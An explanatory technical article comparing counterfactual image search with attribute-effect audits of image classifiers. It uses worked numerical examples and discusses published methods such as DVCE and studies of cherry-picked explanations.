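# Visual counterfactual explanations versus attribute-effect audits of image classifiers

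## Two questions to ask of an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of several classes, for example as smiling or not smiling, as a harmless mole or melanoma, or as one of a thousand kinds of object. Developers usually make one by training a neural network on labelled pictures. Nobody can tell which features drive its predictions by reading the network's numerical weights, and a good result on a test set does not reveal them either. A classifier that detects smiles correctly nine times in ten may still respond to beards or make-up as well as to mouths. One way to find out what a classifier responds to is to edit a picture and compare the predictions before and after. Image-generating models can now make such edits look realistic, and researchers use them in two kinds of test, the visual counterfactual explanation and the attribute-effect audit.

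A smile classifier gives each photograph $x$ of a face a score $f(x)$ between 0 and 1, higher for a smile, and a threshold (often 0.5) turns the score into a prediction. Someone who wants to understand the classifier might ask what small change to one photograph would turn the prediction into "not smiling". Or they might ask how much the score changes, over many faces, when the hair gets longer. The hair example comes from *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019). The two questions need different procedures, and the answer to the first is a picture while the answer to the second is a number, though either could raise a suspicion about hair.

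### Searching for a change

A visual counterfactual explanation is a realistic image, close to the original, that the classifier puts in a different class. Finding one is an optimisation problem. In the form that Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, give it, adapted to a photograph that the classifier counts as smiling, the problem is

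$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') < 0.5 \;\text{ and }\; x' \in \mathcal{M}.$$

Here $x'$ is the edited image, $d$ measures the distance between two images, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of realistic images, called the data manifold. With more than two classes, the classifier gives each class a score, and the condition on $f$ becomes that the target class scores highest. The three requirements are usually called validity (the prediction changes), proximity (the distance is small) and plausibility (the edited image is realistic), as in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026).

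The images on which the prediction switches form the decision boundary, so the search amounts to looking for the nearest realistic image just across it. There are far too many possible images to try one by one. Algorithms therefore follow the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the direction and strength with which a slight change would move the score. They also tend to replace the strict condition on the prediction with a penalty, and minimise

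$$\lambda \cdot \text{loss}\bigl(f(x'), \text{target}\bigr) + d(x, x'),$$

where the loss is large while the prediction is still far from the target, and $\lambda$ sets how much distance the search may spend on getting there.

Without the realism requirement, this procedure can produce adversarial examples, a well-known failure in which the image looks the same as before but gets a different prediction. This happens because neural networks are sensitive to faint patterns of pixel noise that people cannot see, and following the gradient is a very good way to find them. An adversarial example is valid and very close to the original, but it does not show a person anything about smiles.

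Explaining a decision by a search of this kind goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's paper on data-protection law, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They imagined a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can use that information without knowing how the bank's model works. They used the penalty version of the objective above, with squared error as the loss, and tried it on small networks with a handful of inputs rather than on images.

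One of their examples shows how much the "smallest change" depends on which distance $d$ someone chooses. The network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, and the search looked for the smallest change that would bring a student's prediction to the average. One student had a grade-point average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With plain squared distance, the search returned a grade-point average of −1.6, which no student can have, and an exam score of 45.9. For the same student and network, a distance that accounted for how widely each variable ranges in the data gave 3.5 and 33.1. A third distance, which favours changing few variables, left the grade-point average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

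The choice is even harder for images, because there is no agreed way to compare the size of a slight change to the mouth with that of a slight change to the background. Bender and colleagues point out that for a face already near the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", the smallest change that flips the classification may be a mixture of faint changes to unrelated pixels. A single clear change to the mouth would be larger but would explain more.

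Wachter and colleagues did not think the method was ready for photographs. They wanted a better description of what natural images look like before anyone relied on it for them. They also wrote that large-scale statistical analysis would probably uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions.

### The first image versions, and the generators behind them

One early way to keep the edits realistic was to take them from real photographs. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) took photographs of two bird species and looked for the fewest regions of the first that they could replace with regions from the second to change the network's prediction. They swapped the network's internal features for those regions, not the pixels. For a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant, the method picked out the beaks. This explanation is clear, but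 the method can only draw on what the second photograph contains.

Most later work uses a generator, a model that produces new images. For several years this was often a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image. The discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones, and training adjusts the generator until the discriminator does this badly. The space of possible codes is called the latent space. A small move in that space produces a small change in the image, often one that people can name. For example, moving in one direction makes a face older, while another direction makes its hair longer. Editing an existing photograph first requires a code that roughly reproduces it, which another network, called an encoder, can supply.

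The search can then run over codes instead of pixels. The generator turns a code $z$ into an image $G(z)$, and the algorithm adjusts $z$ until the prediction for $G(z)$ changes. This removes most invisible pixel noise, because the generator does not produce it. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018) did this in *xGEMs* with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as hair colour, glasses and smiling. They trained two classifiers to tell black hair from blond. The first was trained on all the faces with either hair colour. The second was trained only on men with black hair and women with blond hair, so gender perfectly predicted the label in its training data.

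Such a feature, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, is called a shortcut. The standard example, retold in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), is a classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because of the snow behind it. In the hair-colour experiment, the researchers planted the shortcut themselves, so they knew what a good test should find. For each face, they searched for a change that flipped the classifier's prediction, then used a separate gender classifier to check whether the apparent gender had changed too. It had for 43% of the faces with the biased classifier and for 17% with the other. The higher rate for the biased classifier is expected, but the 17% is harder to interpret. It could come from a milder shortcut in the ordinary data, or from a generator that tends to change hair and gender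 together regardless of the classifier.

Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, searched over named attributes instead. Their classifier sorted CelebA faces into young and old, and their GAN had a separate control for each attribute, including age. They locked the age control, because the search would otherwise have used it, and left twelve others free. The search started from three women whom the classifier labelled young, and each time it produced a face with glasses that the classifier labelled old. The researchers then found that glasses were much more common among the people labelled old in the training data. The classifier may well have learned this association, though three faces are a small sample.

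Since about 2022 diffusion models have largely taken over from GANs in this work. Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to photographs and having a network estimate the noise. At step $t$ the noisy image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the clean photograph, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. To make a new image the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step. To edit an existing one, the usual recipe adds noise only part of the way, enough to wipe out detail but not the overall layout, and then removes it again.

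On its own this gives back some plausible photograph, with no particular tendency to flip anything. Guidance supplies the tendency. At each step the algorithm adds the gradient of another model, here the classifier under test. The justification is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x).$$

The term $\nabla_x \log p(x)$ comes from the diffusion model and pulls the sample towards images that look like photographs. The term $\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$ comes from the classifier and pulls the sample towards images that score highly for class $y$. Ordinary classifiers are not trained on half-noised images and give poor gradients on them. One solution, used in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022), is to estimate the clean image at every step and give the classifier that estimate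 instead.

New search methods are still appearing. *CounterFlow* (October 2026) applies flow matching, a relative of diffusion, to standard datasets of small images of digits and objects.

### Measuring a chosen change

An attribute-effect audit starts from the other end. The researcher names an attribute, collects $n$ photographs from some population, makes an edited version $x_i^{a}$ of each photograph $x_i$ in which only that attribute differs, and computes the average effect:

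$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl( f(x_i^{a}) - f(x_i) \bigr).$$

Another measure is the flip rate, the share of the $n$ photographs whose prediction changes. It is useful to have both. Suppose that longer hair changes the prediction from "smiling" to "not smiling" for 60 faces in 1,000, and from "not smiling" to "smiling" for another 40. The flip rate is 10%, but the proportion of "smiling" predictions falls by only two percentage points because most of the flips cancel out.

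An auditor can also calculate the uncertainty of the average, which isn't possible for a single image found by search. If the mean change in score over those 1,000 faces is −0.03 and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval runs from about −0.042 to −0.018.

An attribute can go with high scores in existing photographs without affecting them, which is why an audit changes the attribute and measures the result. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this with a toy experiment in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. Each image contained one bar, and a network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Given enough data, the network still learned to ignore colour, so recolouring a bar did not change the prediction and the average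 effect of colour was zero. A popular method based on correlation nevertheless gave colour the highest possible importance. Similarly, in the young/old experiment, a lopsided training set shows only that the classifier could have learned to use glasses as a shortcut. Putting glasses on a few thousand faces and averaging the change in score would be a much better check of whether it did.

Changing only one attribute is easy when recolouring a bar but hard when lengthening someone's hair. Generators learn from photographs in which attributes occur together, so one edit often changes several, a problem known as entanglement. Goyal and colleagues warn that a model instructed to produce a bicycle may add a car as well. The confidence interval does not cover this error. If a thousand edited faces have slightly more make-up as well as longer hair, the estimate will be precise but will measure the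 combined effect of both changes rather than the effect of hair length alone.

A counterfactual search looks for a change to the image that produces a chosen prediction, while an audit makes a chosen change and measures how the prediction changes. Guidance and latent-space search use the classifier's own gradient to shape the edited image. In an audit, the classifier is not used to make an edit such as longer hair, and its prediction may not change at all. Some search algorithms stop as soon as the prediction flips. Others run for a fixed number of steps and may end without a flip, in which case the result is not a valid counterfactual. Because every valid counterfactual flips the prediction by definition, the flip is limited evidence about other images.

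The two also differ in scope. A searched image concerns only the photograph it started from, while an average effect concerns the population that the photographs came from. An effect averaged over celebrity portraits may not hold for passport photographs. However, this difference does not always coincide with the other one. A researcher can lengthen the hair in a single photograph, and *CEBaB* (2022), which deals with text classifiers, separately defines a concept's effect on one input and its effect in general. Researchers can also run a search on thousands of photographs and pool the results, as the hair-colour experiment did. Some of the more useful designs combine the two approaches.

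Audits, like searches, have become more automated. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that can write its own editing instructions, pass them to an image-editing model and compare the classifier's scores.

### One word for both

Both kinds of test are reasonably called "counterfactual", because both concern an image that could have existed but didn't. Wachter and colleagues already had to distinguish their counterfactuals, in which the decision changes by definition, from those used in fairness research. A fairness counterfactual changes a person's race or sex, and a fair system must still return the same decision.

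The word "counterfactual" still covers both questions. *Questioning the AI* (2020), an interview study with 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM, listed questions that people ask about AI systems. "What if" is about how the prediction changes when the input does, and "How to be that" is about the change, often the smallest one, that would produce a different prediction. The study classed both as counterfactual questions, and after a pilot round the researchers put them on a single card to save time.

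## What one flipped prediction does and does not show, worked with numbers

A made-up smile classifier with only two inputs is enough to show how a search and an audit can give different impressions of the same system. Let $m$ be the shape of the mouth, from 0 for a frown to 1 for a broad grin, and let $h$ be the length of the hair, from 0 for cropped to 1 for long. The classifier computes the score

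$$s = 4m + 0.5h - 2$$

and predicts "smiling" if $s$ is 0 or above. Over its full range the mouth can move the score by 4 and the hair by only 0.5, so the mouth matters eight times as much. Nobody has such a simple formula for a real image classifier, but here it supplies the right answer, against which to check both kinds of test.

### One classifier, two explanations

Take a face with $m = 0.45$ and $h = 0$. Its score is −0.2, so the prediction is "not smiling", and any edit with $4\,\Delta m + 0.5\,\Delta h = 0.2$ brings it to the threshold. If both attributes cost the same, the search minimises $\Delta m^2 + \Delta h^2$. The shortest route to the boundary runs at right angles to it, in the direction $(4, 0.5)$, which gives

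$$(\Delta m, \Delta h) = \frac{0.2}{4^2 + 0.5^2}\,(4,\ 0.5) \approx (0.049,\ 0.006).$$

The mouth does nearly all the work, and the edited picture shows a slightly wider smile. This is a good explanation of the classifier.

Now suppose the search runs in the latent space of a generator that moves hair ten times as easily as mouths, perhaps because hair varied more in its training photographs. A step in the code that would change the mouth by 0.01 changes the hair by 0.1. The search measures distance in the code, so it minimises $\Delta m^2 + (\Delta h/10)^2$. Writing $u$ for $\Delta h/10$ turns the condition into $4\,\Delta m + 5u = 0.2$, and the same calculation gives

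$$\Delta m = \frac{0.2 \times 4}{41} \approx 0.020, \qquad \Delta h = 10 \times \frac{0.2 \times 5}{41} \approx 0.244.$$

The hair grows by a quarter of its range and the mouth hardly moves. Someone looking at this picture would probably conclude that the classifier relies on hair, although the classifier has not changed. A distance that adds up the absolute changes, and so favours changing few attributes, makes the picture more misleading. Flipping the prediction then takes a distance of 0.05 through the mouth alone and 0.04 through the hair alone, so the search leaves the mouth as it was and lengthens the hair by 0.4.

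*Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (Pegios, Feragen and colleagues, 2024) proposes correcting for this dependence on the code by measuring each step by how much it changes the generator's output. If $J$ is the matrix of the output's rates of change with respect to the code, the search follows $(J^\top J)^{-1}$ times the gradient instead of the gradient itself. In the example, $J$ has 1 and 10 on its diagonal and the gradient in the code is $(4, 5)$. The corrected step is $(4, 0.05)$ in the code, which is $(4, 0.5)$ in mouth and hair, exactly the direction of the first search. The paper's experiments use tables of census and credit records, not photographs. The method also leaves open how to measure distance between two images. Measured pixel by pixel, longer hair is a big change because hair covers more of the picture than a mouth.

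A further problem with the $\Delta m = 0.020$, $\Delta h = 0.244$ edit is that neither change flips the prediction by itself. The mouth adds 0.078 to the score and the hair adds 0.122, but the flip requires 0.2, so undoing either change returns the prediction to "not smiling". More people should undo the changes one at a time as a check. This takes little effort, but it requires a generator that can alter one attribute without the other.

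An audit of the same classifier lengthens everyone's hair from 0 to 1, which raises the score by 0.5 for every face. If $m$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the prediction flips only for faces with $m$ between 0.375 and 0.5, which is 12.5% of them. Moving the mouth from 0 to 1 flips every face. Hair can flip only faces that were already within 0.5 of the threshold, so a face with $m = 0.2$ gets the same prediction at any hair length. The 12.5% therefore depends on how many ambiguous mouths the population contains. If every face had an obvious grin or frown, hair might flip no predictions, but its average effect on the score would still be 0.5.

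### Searching until something flips

A search keeps an edit because it flipped the prediction. This selection on the outcome would make single flips hard to interpret even with a perfect generator.

Suppose there are 200 possible edits to a face, such as longer hair, a darker background or a slightly bigger nose. Each has a 1% chance of flipping the classifier's prediction for any given face, independently of the others. None of them matters much, since applying any one to 1,000 faces changes about ten predictions. But the chance that all 200 fail on a particular face is $0.99^{200} \approx 0.134$, so a search that tries them all finds a flip for about 87% of faces.

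Another classifier might give the same 87% because one edit flips 87% of faces and the other 199 do nothing. This second classifier depends heavily on a single attribute, while the first depends heavily on none, yet the search succeeds equally often on both. One picture from each would not distinguish them either. An attribute-effect audit does, by applying the edit that the search found to fresh images, picked without regard to whether the edit works on them. It flips 1% of those images for the first classifier and 87% for the second. Counting which edits turn up most often across many searches would also help, although an edit's frequency among flips is not the same as the size of its effect.

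The independence assumption is unrealistic. In the mouth-and-hair classifier, almost any edit that raises the score flips a face with $m = 0.499$, and very few flip one with $m = 0.1$. Real flips probably cluster in the same way, which would lower the 87%. But a search that follows the gradient moves directly toward edits that work, among far more than 200 possibilities, which raises the chance of finding a flip. Adversarial examples are so easy to find for the same reason.

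Some methods come close to the blind version. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular one for tabular data, the random variant of a program called DiCE. This variant replaces one randomly chosen feature with the value from another person's record, then two features, then three, and returns the first altered record that gets a different prediction. A different random seed can therefore produce a different explanation of the same decision.

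### Many flips for one picture

With 200 edits at 1% each, about 60% of faces have two or more flips available, and the distance measure usually determines which one people see. Hinns and colleagues show that switching between two standard distance measures can change which one ranks first. Their invented loan applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000, and five different changes would each get her the loan. If distance is the number of features changed, the top-ranked option is a man earning €28,000. If it is straight-line distance after rescaling each feature, the top-ranked option is a 31-year-old woman with a permanent job and €26,000, though only by a narrow margin (1.025 against 1.044). A lender who would rather not mention gender could look at the five options and then choose the distance that gives the convenient answer.

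An outsider would have trouble noticing that a search avoided sensitive features. In one of their tests on census data, a provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes while secretly avoiding sex, relationship and marital status. The first ten cases looked consistent with the claim, but eight of the first 100 did not. In another test, they compared unrestricted searches with searches barred from changing the sensitive features, pairing the runs by random seed. The barred search changed fewer features on average in 25 of 100 pairs, so even an explanation with unusually few changes is not evidence that the search was unrestricted.

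Counterfactual explanations can disagree without anyone acting in bad faith. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, ran ten counterfactual methods and two others on 40 tabular datasets, producing more than 192,000 explanations, and found high disagreement between methods. Someone with several of the counterfactuals could often pick one that included a chosen feature or one that left it out. The study covered only tabular data, but images offer many more ways to make a small change, so it would be surprising if the problem were smaller there.

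The existence of many counterfactuals for one prediction is mostly a problem when someone shows one flip and withholds the rest. Wachter and colleagues thought that several diverse counterfactuals would often be more informative than the single closest one. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) found that ten algorithms' explanations for one credit applicant varied widely, but it also notes that this variety can be useful to data scientists debugging their own company's model. Each flip gives them another thing to check.

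### Causes of effects, effects of causes

The two tests correspond to a distinction statisticians make between the effect of a cause ("What happens to the prediction if the hair gets longer?") and the cause of an effect ("Why did this face count as not smiling?"). Gelman and Imbens (2013), in *Why Ask Why?*, observe that statistical methods deal mostly with the first kind of question, because a particular outcome generally has no single cause to estimate. They still consider "why" questions useful for checking a model and generating hypotheses, but think the answers have to be stated as effects of causes.

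This fits image classifiers well, except that the effect on a single image can be measured. A doctor never sees the same patient both with and without a drug, so the drug's effect on that patient remains unknown. Anyone with access to a classifier can run it on the same face with short hair and with long hair, and learn the exact effect on that face if the edit changes only the hair length. This doesn't settle which of the many edits that flip the prediction should be called the reason for it.

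*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) makes this more precise by separating necessity from sufficiency. A feature's value is necessary for a prediction to the extent that changing it alone changes the prediction, and sufficient to the extent that the prediction survives when the value is held fixed and everything else varies. Counterfactual searches look for necessary values. For the face with $m = 0.45$, short hair is necessary, because with $h = 1$ the score would be 0.3 and the prediction would change to "smiling".

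That is true but misleading as a description of the classifier. Long hair would flip the prediction for a quarter of the short-haired faces classified as not smiling (those with $m$ from 0.375 to 0.5, out of those from 0 to 0.5). Short hair also does not guarantee the prediction, since the classifier labels half of all short-haired faces as smiling. A mouth value below 0.375, however, is sufficient for "not smiling" whatever the hair length.

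Minor features can flip predictions in real data too. Mothilal and colleagues used a German credit dataset with 20 features and ranked the features with LIME and SHAP, two methods that score how much each one contributes to a prediction. Searching for flips by changing only one of the top three features never worked more than half the time, and often worked less than 30% of the time. Changing the other 17 together almost always worked. Because this compares changing 17 features with changing one, it doesn't make the rankings wrong, but it does mean that a feature can appear in a valid counterfactual without being among the ones that usually matter most.

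*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) directly compares single faces with a population. Its classifier sorts the celebrity portraits of CelebA into young and old, and a GAN edits the portraits. The paper shows a man and a woman whom the classifier labelled "young". Giving them grey hair changed the man's prediction to "old" but left the woman's at "young", so either example alone would give a reader the wrong idea of how grey hair affects the classifier's predictions.

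They then made the same edit to all 1,505 test faces that the classifier called young and that did not already have grey hair. This flipped the prediction for 31.8% of them: 58.0% of the men and 18.1% of the women. Hair colour matters to this classifier, and it seems to matter much more for men. The researchers caution that the grey-haired images were of poorer quality, possibly because the dataset has few grey-haired people, and that this may have contributed to the flip in the man's picture. Poorer image quality may also have affected the percentages.

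Adding glasses flipped the prediction for only 0.2% of the faces that didn't have them. In the search by Liu and colleagues, all three women acquired glasses on the way from "young" to "old". These results don't contradict each other, because the classifiers and generators differ and the search could also alter eleven other attributes. But the gap between one in 500 and three out of three shows why a handful of searched images is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

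*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that readers tend to extend a counterfactual about one case to unrelated ones and become overconfident. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people on what four kinds of explanation do and do not convey. A counterfactual doesn't show how important a feature is, for one decision or in general, but a reader may infer it. Counterfactuals misled participants less than charts of feature importance did, though participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand. The study used simple models and no photographs. A realistic picture of a face may well be easier to understand, and if the pattern holds, readers may also read too much into it.

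### What a search can find and an audit can miss

A single flip is still useful evidence. Brughmans and colleagues point out that a counterfactual is always correct in one sense, because making the change does change the prediction. That fact about the classifier at one image can refute a universal claim. If a developer says that hair never affects the smile prediction, one pair of images that differ only in hair but get different predictions disproves it. For legally protected attributes, one flip can be enough. Verma and colleagues take a prediction that changes with a sensitive feature as evidence of bias in the model, and a rejected applicant has little reason to care how many other people's predictions the same change would have flipped.

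The worked classifier supports the search in another way. If the weight on hair were 0 instead of 0.5, the cheapest edit would leave the hair alone, however easily the generator moved it. So when an ideal search changes the hair, the classifier must respond to hair at least a little. The search exaggerated a real dependence, but it did not invent one. (A generator that cannot change the mouth without the hair breaks this argument.)

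Most importantly, a counterfactual can reveal a change in hair that nobody thought to test beforehand. An audit measures only the attributes on its list. CelebA has labels for 40, and Bjøru and colleagues used a small subset, chosen by how strongly each attribute correlated with the label. They warn against choosing attributes by what ought to guide the classifier, because the list could then omit the behaviour an auditor would want to know about. Testing every combination is impractical, since 40 yes-or-no attributes have about a trillion. Auditors therefore tend to change one attribute at a time, and can miss attributes that matter only together. In the age classifier, glasses alone had almost no effect, but grey hair flipped the prediction for 81% of the men who already wore glasses and 56% of those who did not. The two attributes could interact, or the men with glasses could already have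 looked older and been nearer the decision boundary. There were also only 43 men with glasses.

Audits, like searches, depend on the generator. Suppose the edit that lengthens hair from 0 to 1 also raises $m$ by 0.05, too little for most people to notice. The score then rises by 0.7 instead of 0.5, and the flip rate is 17.5% instead of 12.5%. Even a generator that matched the training photographs perfectly could make this error. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) shows that generators can reproduce the same distribution of images and still give qualitatively different results when used to change one attribute. Bjøru and colleagues describe how this might happen in their experiment. Their generator represents age only as "young" or "old", so it may slightly shift the apparent age of someone in between while changing another attribute, and the flip would then be credited to the wrong attribute.

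Finally, effects in opposite directions can cancel in an average. Suppose glasses raise the smile score by 1 in half the images and lower it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is zero, although glasses change the score in every image. With short hair and evenly spread mouths, they flip a quarter of all predictions, but the flips in the two directions balance, so the share of "smiling" predictions stays at 50%. An auditor could detect the effect from the flip rate or from the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is 1. A search could also find the glasses, but only from the half of the faces where they push the score towards the threshold, and glasses alone would flip the prediction in just half of those. To learn how the effect differs between the two halves, an auditor has to average each one separately. This is easy if the halves are men and women, but much harder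 if they are, say, photographs lit from the left and from the right.

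## Searching for flips on ImageNet with a diffusion model

ImageNet is a standard collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, some as similar as two breeds of spaniel. Searching for flips is harder here than with young and old faces, because the generator has to produce realistic images of all these classes. Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations (DVCE), the 2022 method of Augustin and colleagues, was by their account the first that could find flips for any ImageNet classifier. Its pictures are often convincing, but it is less clear how much of each picture comes from the classifier under test, and later methods have only partly solved that problem.

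### One step of the search

As is usual, DVCE adds some noise to the image and then removes it. It runs 100 of the 200 noising steps. Augustin and colleagues also tried 50 and 150 steps, and found that 100 gave the best compromise between staying close to the original and showing features of the new class.

It removes the noise with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels. A model trained with labels could generate a good image of a cheetah by itself, but with this one, any information about what makes a cheetah has to come from a classifier.

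At each step the diffusion model estimates the noise $\hat\epsilon$ in the current image $x_t$. Rearranging the noising formula then gives an estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

DVCE gives this estimate to the classifier and computes two gradients with respect to $x_t$. One is the gradient of $\log f_y(\hat x_0)$, where $f_y$ is the score for the target class $y$. The other is the gradient of $d(x, \hat x_0)$, the distance from the original photograph $x$. It combines them into

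$$g = C_c\,\frac{\nabla \log f_y(\hat x_0)}{\lVert\nabla \log f_y(\hat x_0)\rVert} \;-\; C_d\,\frac{\nabla d(x,\hat x_0)}{\lVert\nabla d(x,\hat x_0)\rVert}.$$

The first fraction is the direction that raises the target score fastest. The second is the direction that increases the distance from the original fastest, so subtracting it pulls the image back. Dividing each gradient by its length keeps only its direction, so the constants $C_c = 0.1$ and $C_d = 0.15$ set the strengths. The distance is the sum of absolute pixel differences, which tends to concentrate the changes in a few places.

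The diffusion model proposes the next, slightly less noisy image as a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta$ and variance $\Sigma_\theta$. DVCE shifts the mean to

$$\mu_t = \mu_\theta + \Sigma_\theta\,\lVert\mu_\theta\rVert\, g$$

and draws the next image from the shifted distribution. The factor $\lVert\mu_\theta\rVert$ scales the shift to the size of the image, and $\Sigma_\theta$ makes it smaller as the noise runs out.

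The divisions let DVCE use the same two constants across images and classifiers, although some edits still came out blurry and others failed because the original looked too little like the target class. Augustin and colleagues could not find one setting that worked across images for Blended Diffusion, which edits images using the raw gradients. As a side effect, the divisions keep the push towards the target class just as strong after the prediction has flipped. In the main comparison, the edited images had an average target score of 0.93, well past the decision boundary, so the edits are probably larger than a flip requires.

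### A borrowed gradient

The procedure described so far mostly fails for ordinary classifiers. Augustin and colleagues tried it on Swin, an accurate modern classifier, with a photograph of a ladybug and the target class "weevil". The weevil score reached 0.99, but the picture hardly changed. Even with the diffusion model, the search found something very like an adversarial example.

Robust classifiers, trained to resist adversarial examples, do much better because an edit usually has to make a visible change to raise their scores. But they are less accurate, so people often want other classifiers explained. DVCE therefore tests an ordinary classifier with the help of a robust one's gradient.

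To see how this works, draw the tested classifier's gradient as an arrow pointing east and the robust classifier's as an arrow pointing north. Then draw a line 30° to either side of east. In three or more dimensions, these lines become a cone around the eastward arrow. If the robust arrow lies inside the cone, DVCE uses it unchanged. If it lies outside, as north does, DVCE swings it towards the east until it reaches the edge of the cone, so the step points 30° north of east. Written out, that direction is

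$$u = \cos 30^\circ \,\hat v + \sin 30^\circ \,\hat n,$$

where $\hat v$ points along the tested classifier's gradient and $\hat n$ along the part of the robust gradient at right angles to it. DVCE uses this direction in place of the first fraction in $g$. The right angle in the drawing may be fairly realistic. These images consist of almost 200,000 numbers, and in a space that large two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

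Because two classifiers guide the image, its final features might come from either one. Augustin and colleagues reply that a step inside the cone always raises the tested classifier's score but may not raise the robust one's. This is correct for small steps, although the formula would fail if the two gradients were more than 120° apart, which is unlikely when both are computed for the same class. A small step at 30° to the tested classifier's gradient raises its score 87% as much as a step of the same length along the gradient.

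However, all of that rise comes from the eastward part of the step. The northward part is at right angles to the tested classifier's gradient, so to a first approximation it doesn't change that classifier's score. It probably does supply much of what people see, since the eastward direction alone left the ladybug looking the same. But the approximation holds only for one small step. Over 100 steps, the tested classifier receives images that already contain the new features, which can then affect its gradient. It is therefore probably too harsh to say that DVCE combines an adversarial example for one classifier with a visible explanation of another.

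The experiments give mixed evidence on how much the images depend on the robust classifier. When Augustin and colleagues narrowed the cone to 15° or less, features of the target class often failed to appear, while at 30° they appeared in every image shown. The visible features therefore seem to need a substantial contribution from the robust classifier. But when they paired three ordinary classifiers with three robust ones, swapping the robust classifier changed the images about as little as changing the random seed did. The three robust classifiers had similar robustness training, though, so they may have shared the same features.

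Edits towards "Granny Smith" provide better evidence for DVCE. They added text when the robust classifier was itself under test, but not when it only helped to explain Swin and another ordinary classifier, ConvNeXt. So at least one of the robust classifier's features did not get through the cone. It would be good to test this deliberately by planting a shortcut in only one of the two classifiers.

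The main evaluation does not help with this question, because it used a robust classifier and left out the cone. Twenty machine-learning researchers looked at images from DVCE, Blended Diffusion and an older method that searches pixels directly. They found meaningful features of the target class in 62% of the DVCE images, compared with 39% for Blended Diffusion and 48% for the pixel search. They rated 35% of the DVCE images as realistic, compared with 52% for Blended Diffusion and 25% for the pixel search.

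Blended Diffusion did well on realism partly because it sometimes changed almost nothing. Its attempt to turn a siamang into a gorilla looked realistic to 80% of the participants but gorilla-like to 20%. DVCE scored best on an automatic measure of realism that compares the edited images with real photographs of the target classes (17.6, against 27.9 for Blended Diffusion and 25.6 for the pixel search; lower is better). Both evaluations measure picture quality, and a realistic picture with the right features may still not correctly explain why the classifier changed its prediction.

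DVCE is more useful for raising suspicions. Edits towards "white shark" added the bars of a diver's cage, edits towards "tench", a fish, added human faces and hands, and edits towards "bee" added flowers but no bee. The training photographs could explain these edits, since many of the sharks were behind cages, anglers were holding the tench, and the flowers were often much larger than the bees. Edits towards "tiger cat" produced tigers' faces, and the training images for that class included actual tigers, an error in the dataset that matters whichever classifier is used.

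### Are these just adversarial examples?

The unchanged ladybug illustrates a general argument. Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation* that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples solve the same optimisation problem, yet people find counterfactual explanations helpful and adversarial examples baffling.

Wachter and colleagues had noticed the resemblance and gave two reasons for the difference. They said that research on adversarial examples used unsuitable distances, which favour tiny changes to many pixels, and that the altered images do not describe a possible world because they do not come from the space of real images.

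Browne and Swift reject both. Other researchers have shown that changing a single pixel, the fewest possible, is often enough to flip a prediction, yet such a change explains nothing. Adversarial images can also occur in possible worlds, since they can still fool a classifier after someone prints them and photographs the print with a cheap camera.

Their own explanation is that the two kinds of result differ in what the search varies. A loan applicant can understand "Your income would have had to be £45,000" because income means something to people, whereas the redness of one pixel does not. If they are right, a better distance measure or algorithm will not be enough, and the search has to vary something people have a concept of.

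They are right about the formula they analyse, but it leaves out the realism requirement. That requirement helps only as far as the generator enforces it, and the diffusion model did not enforce it for the ladybug. The formula also leaves out whether the new prediction is correct. Suppose a search repaints a zebra as a brown horse and the classifier predicts "sorrel", ImageNet's label for such a horse. The prediction is correct, so the image is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. Now suppose that adding a diver's cage to a picture of some other fish makes the classifier predict "white shark". That prediction is wrong, and the cage that caused it is plainly visible. The image is both an adversarial example and a good explanation, and someone looking for shortcuts would learn more from it than from the horse.

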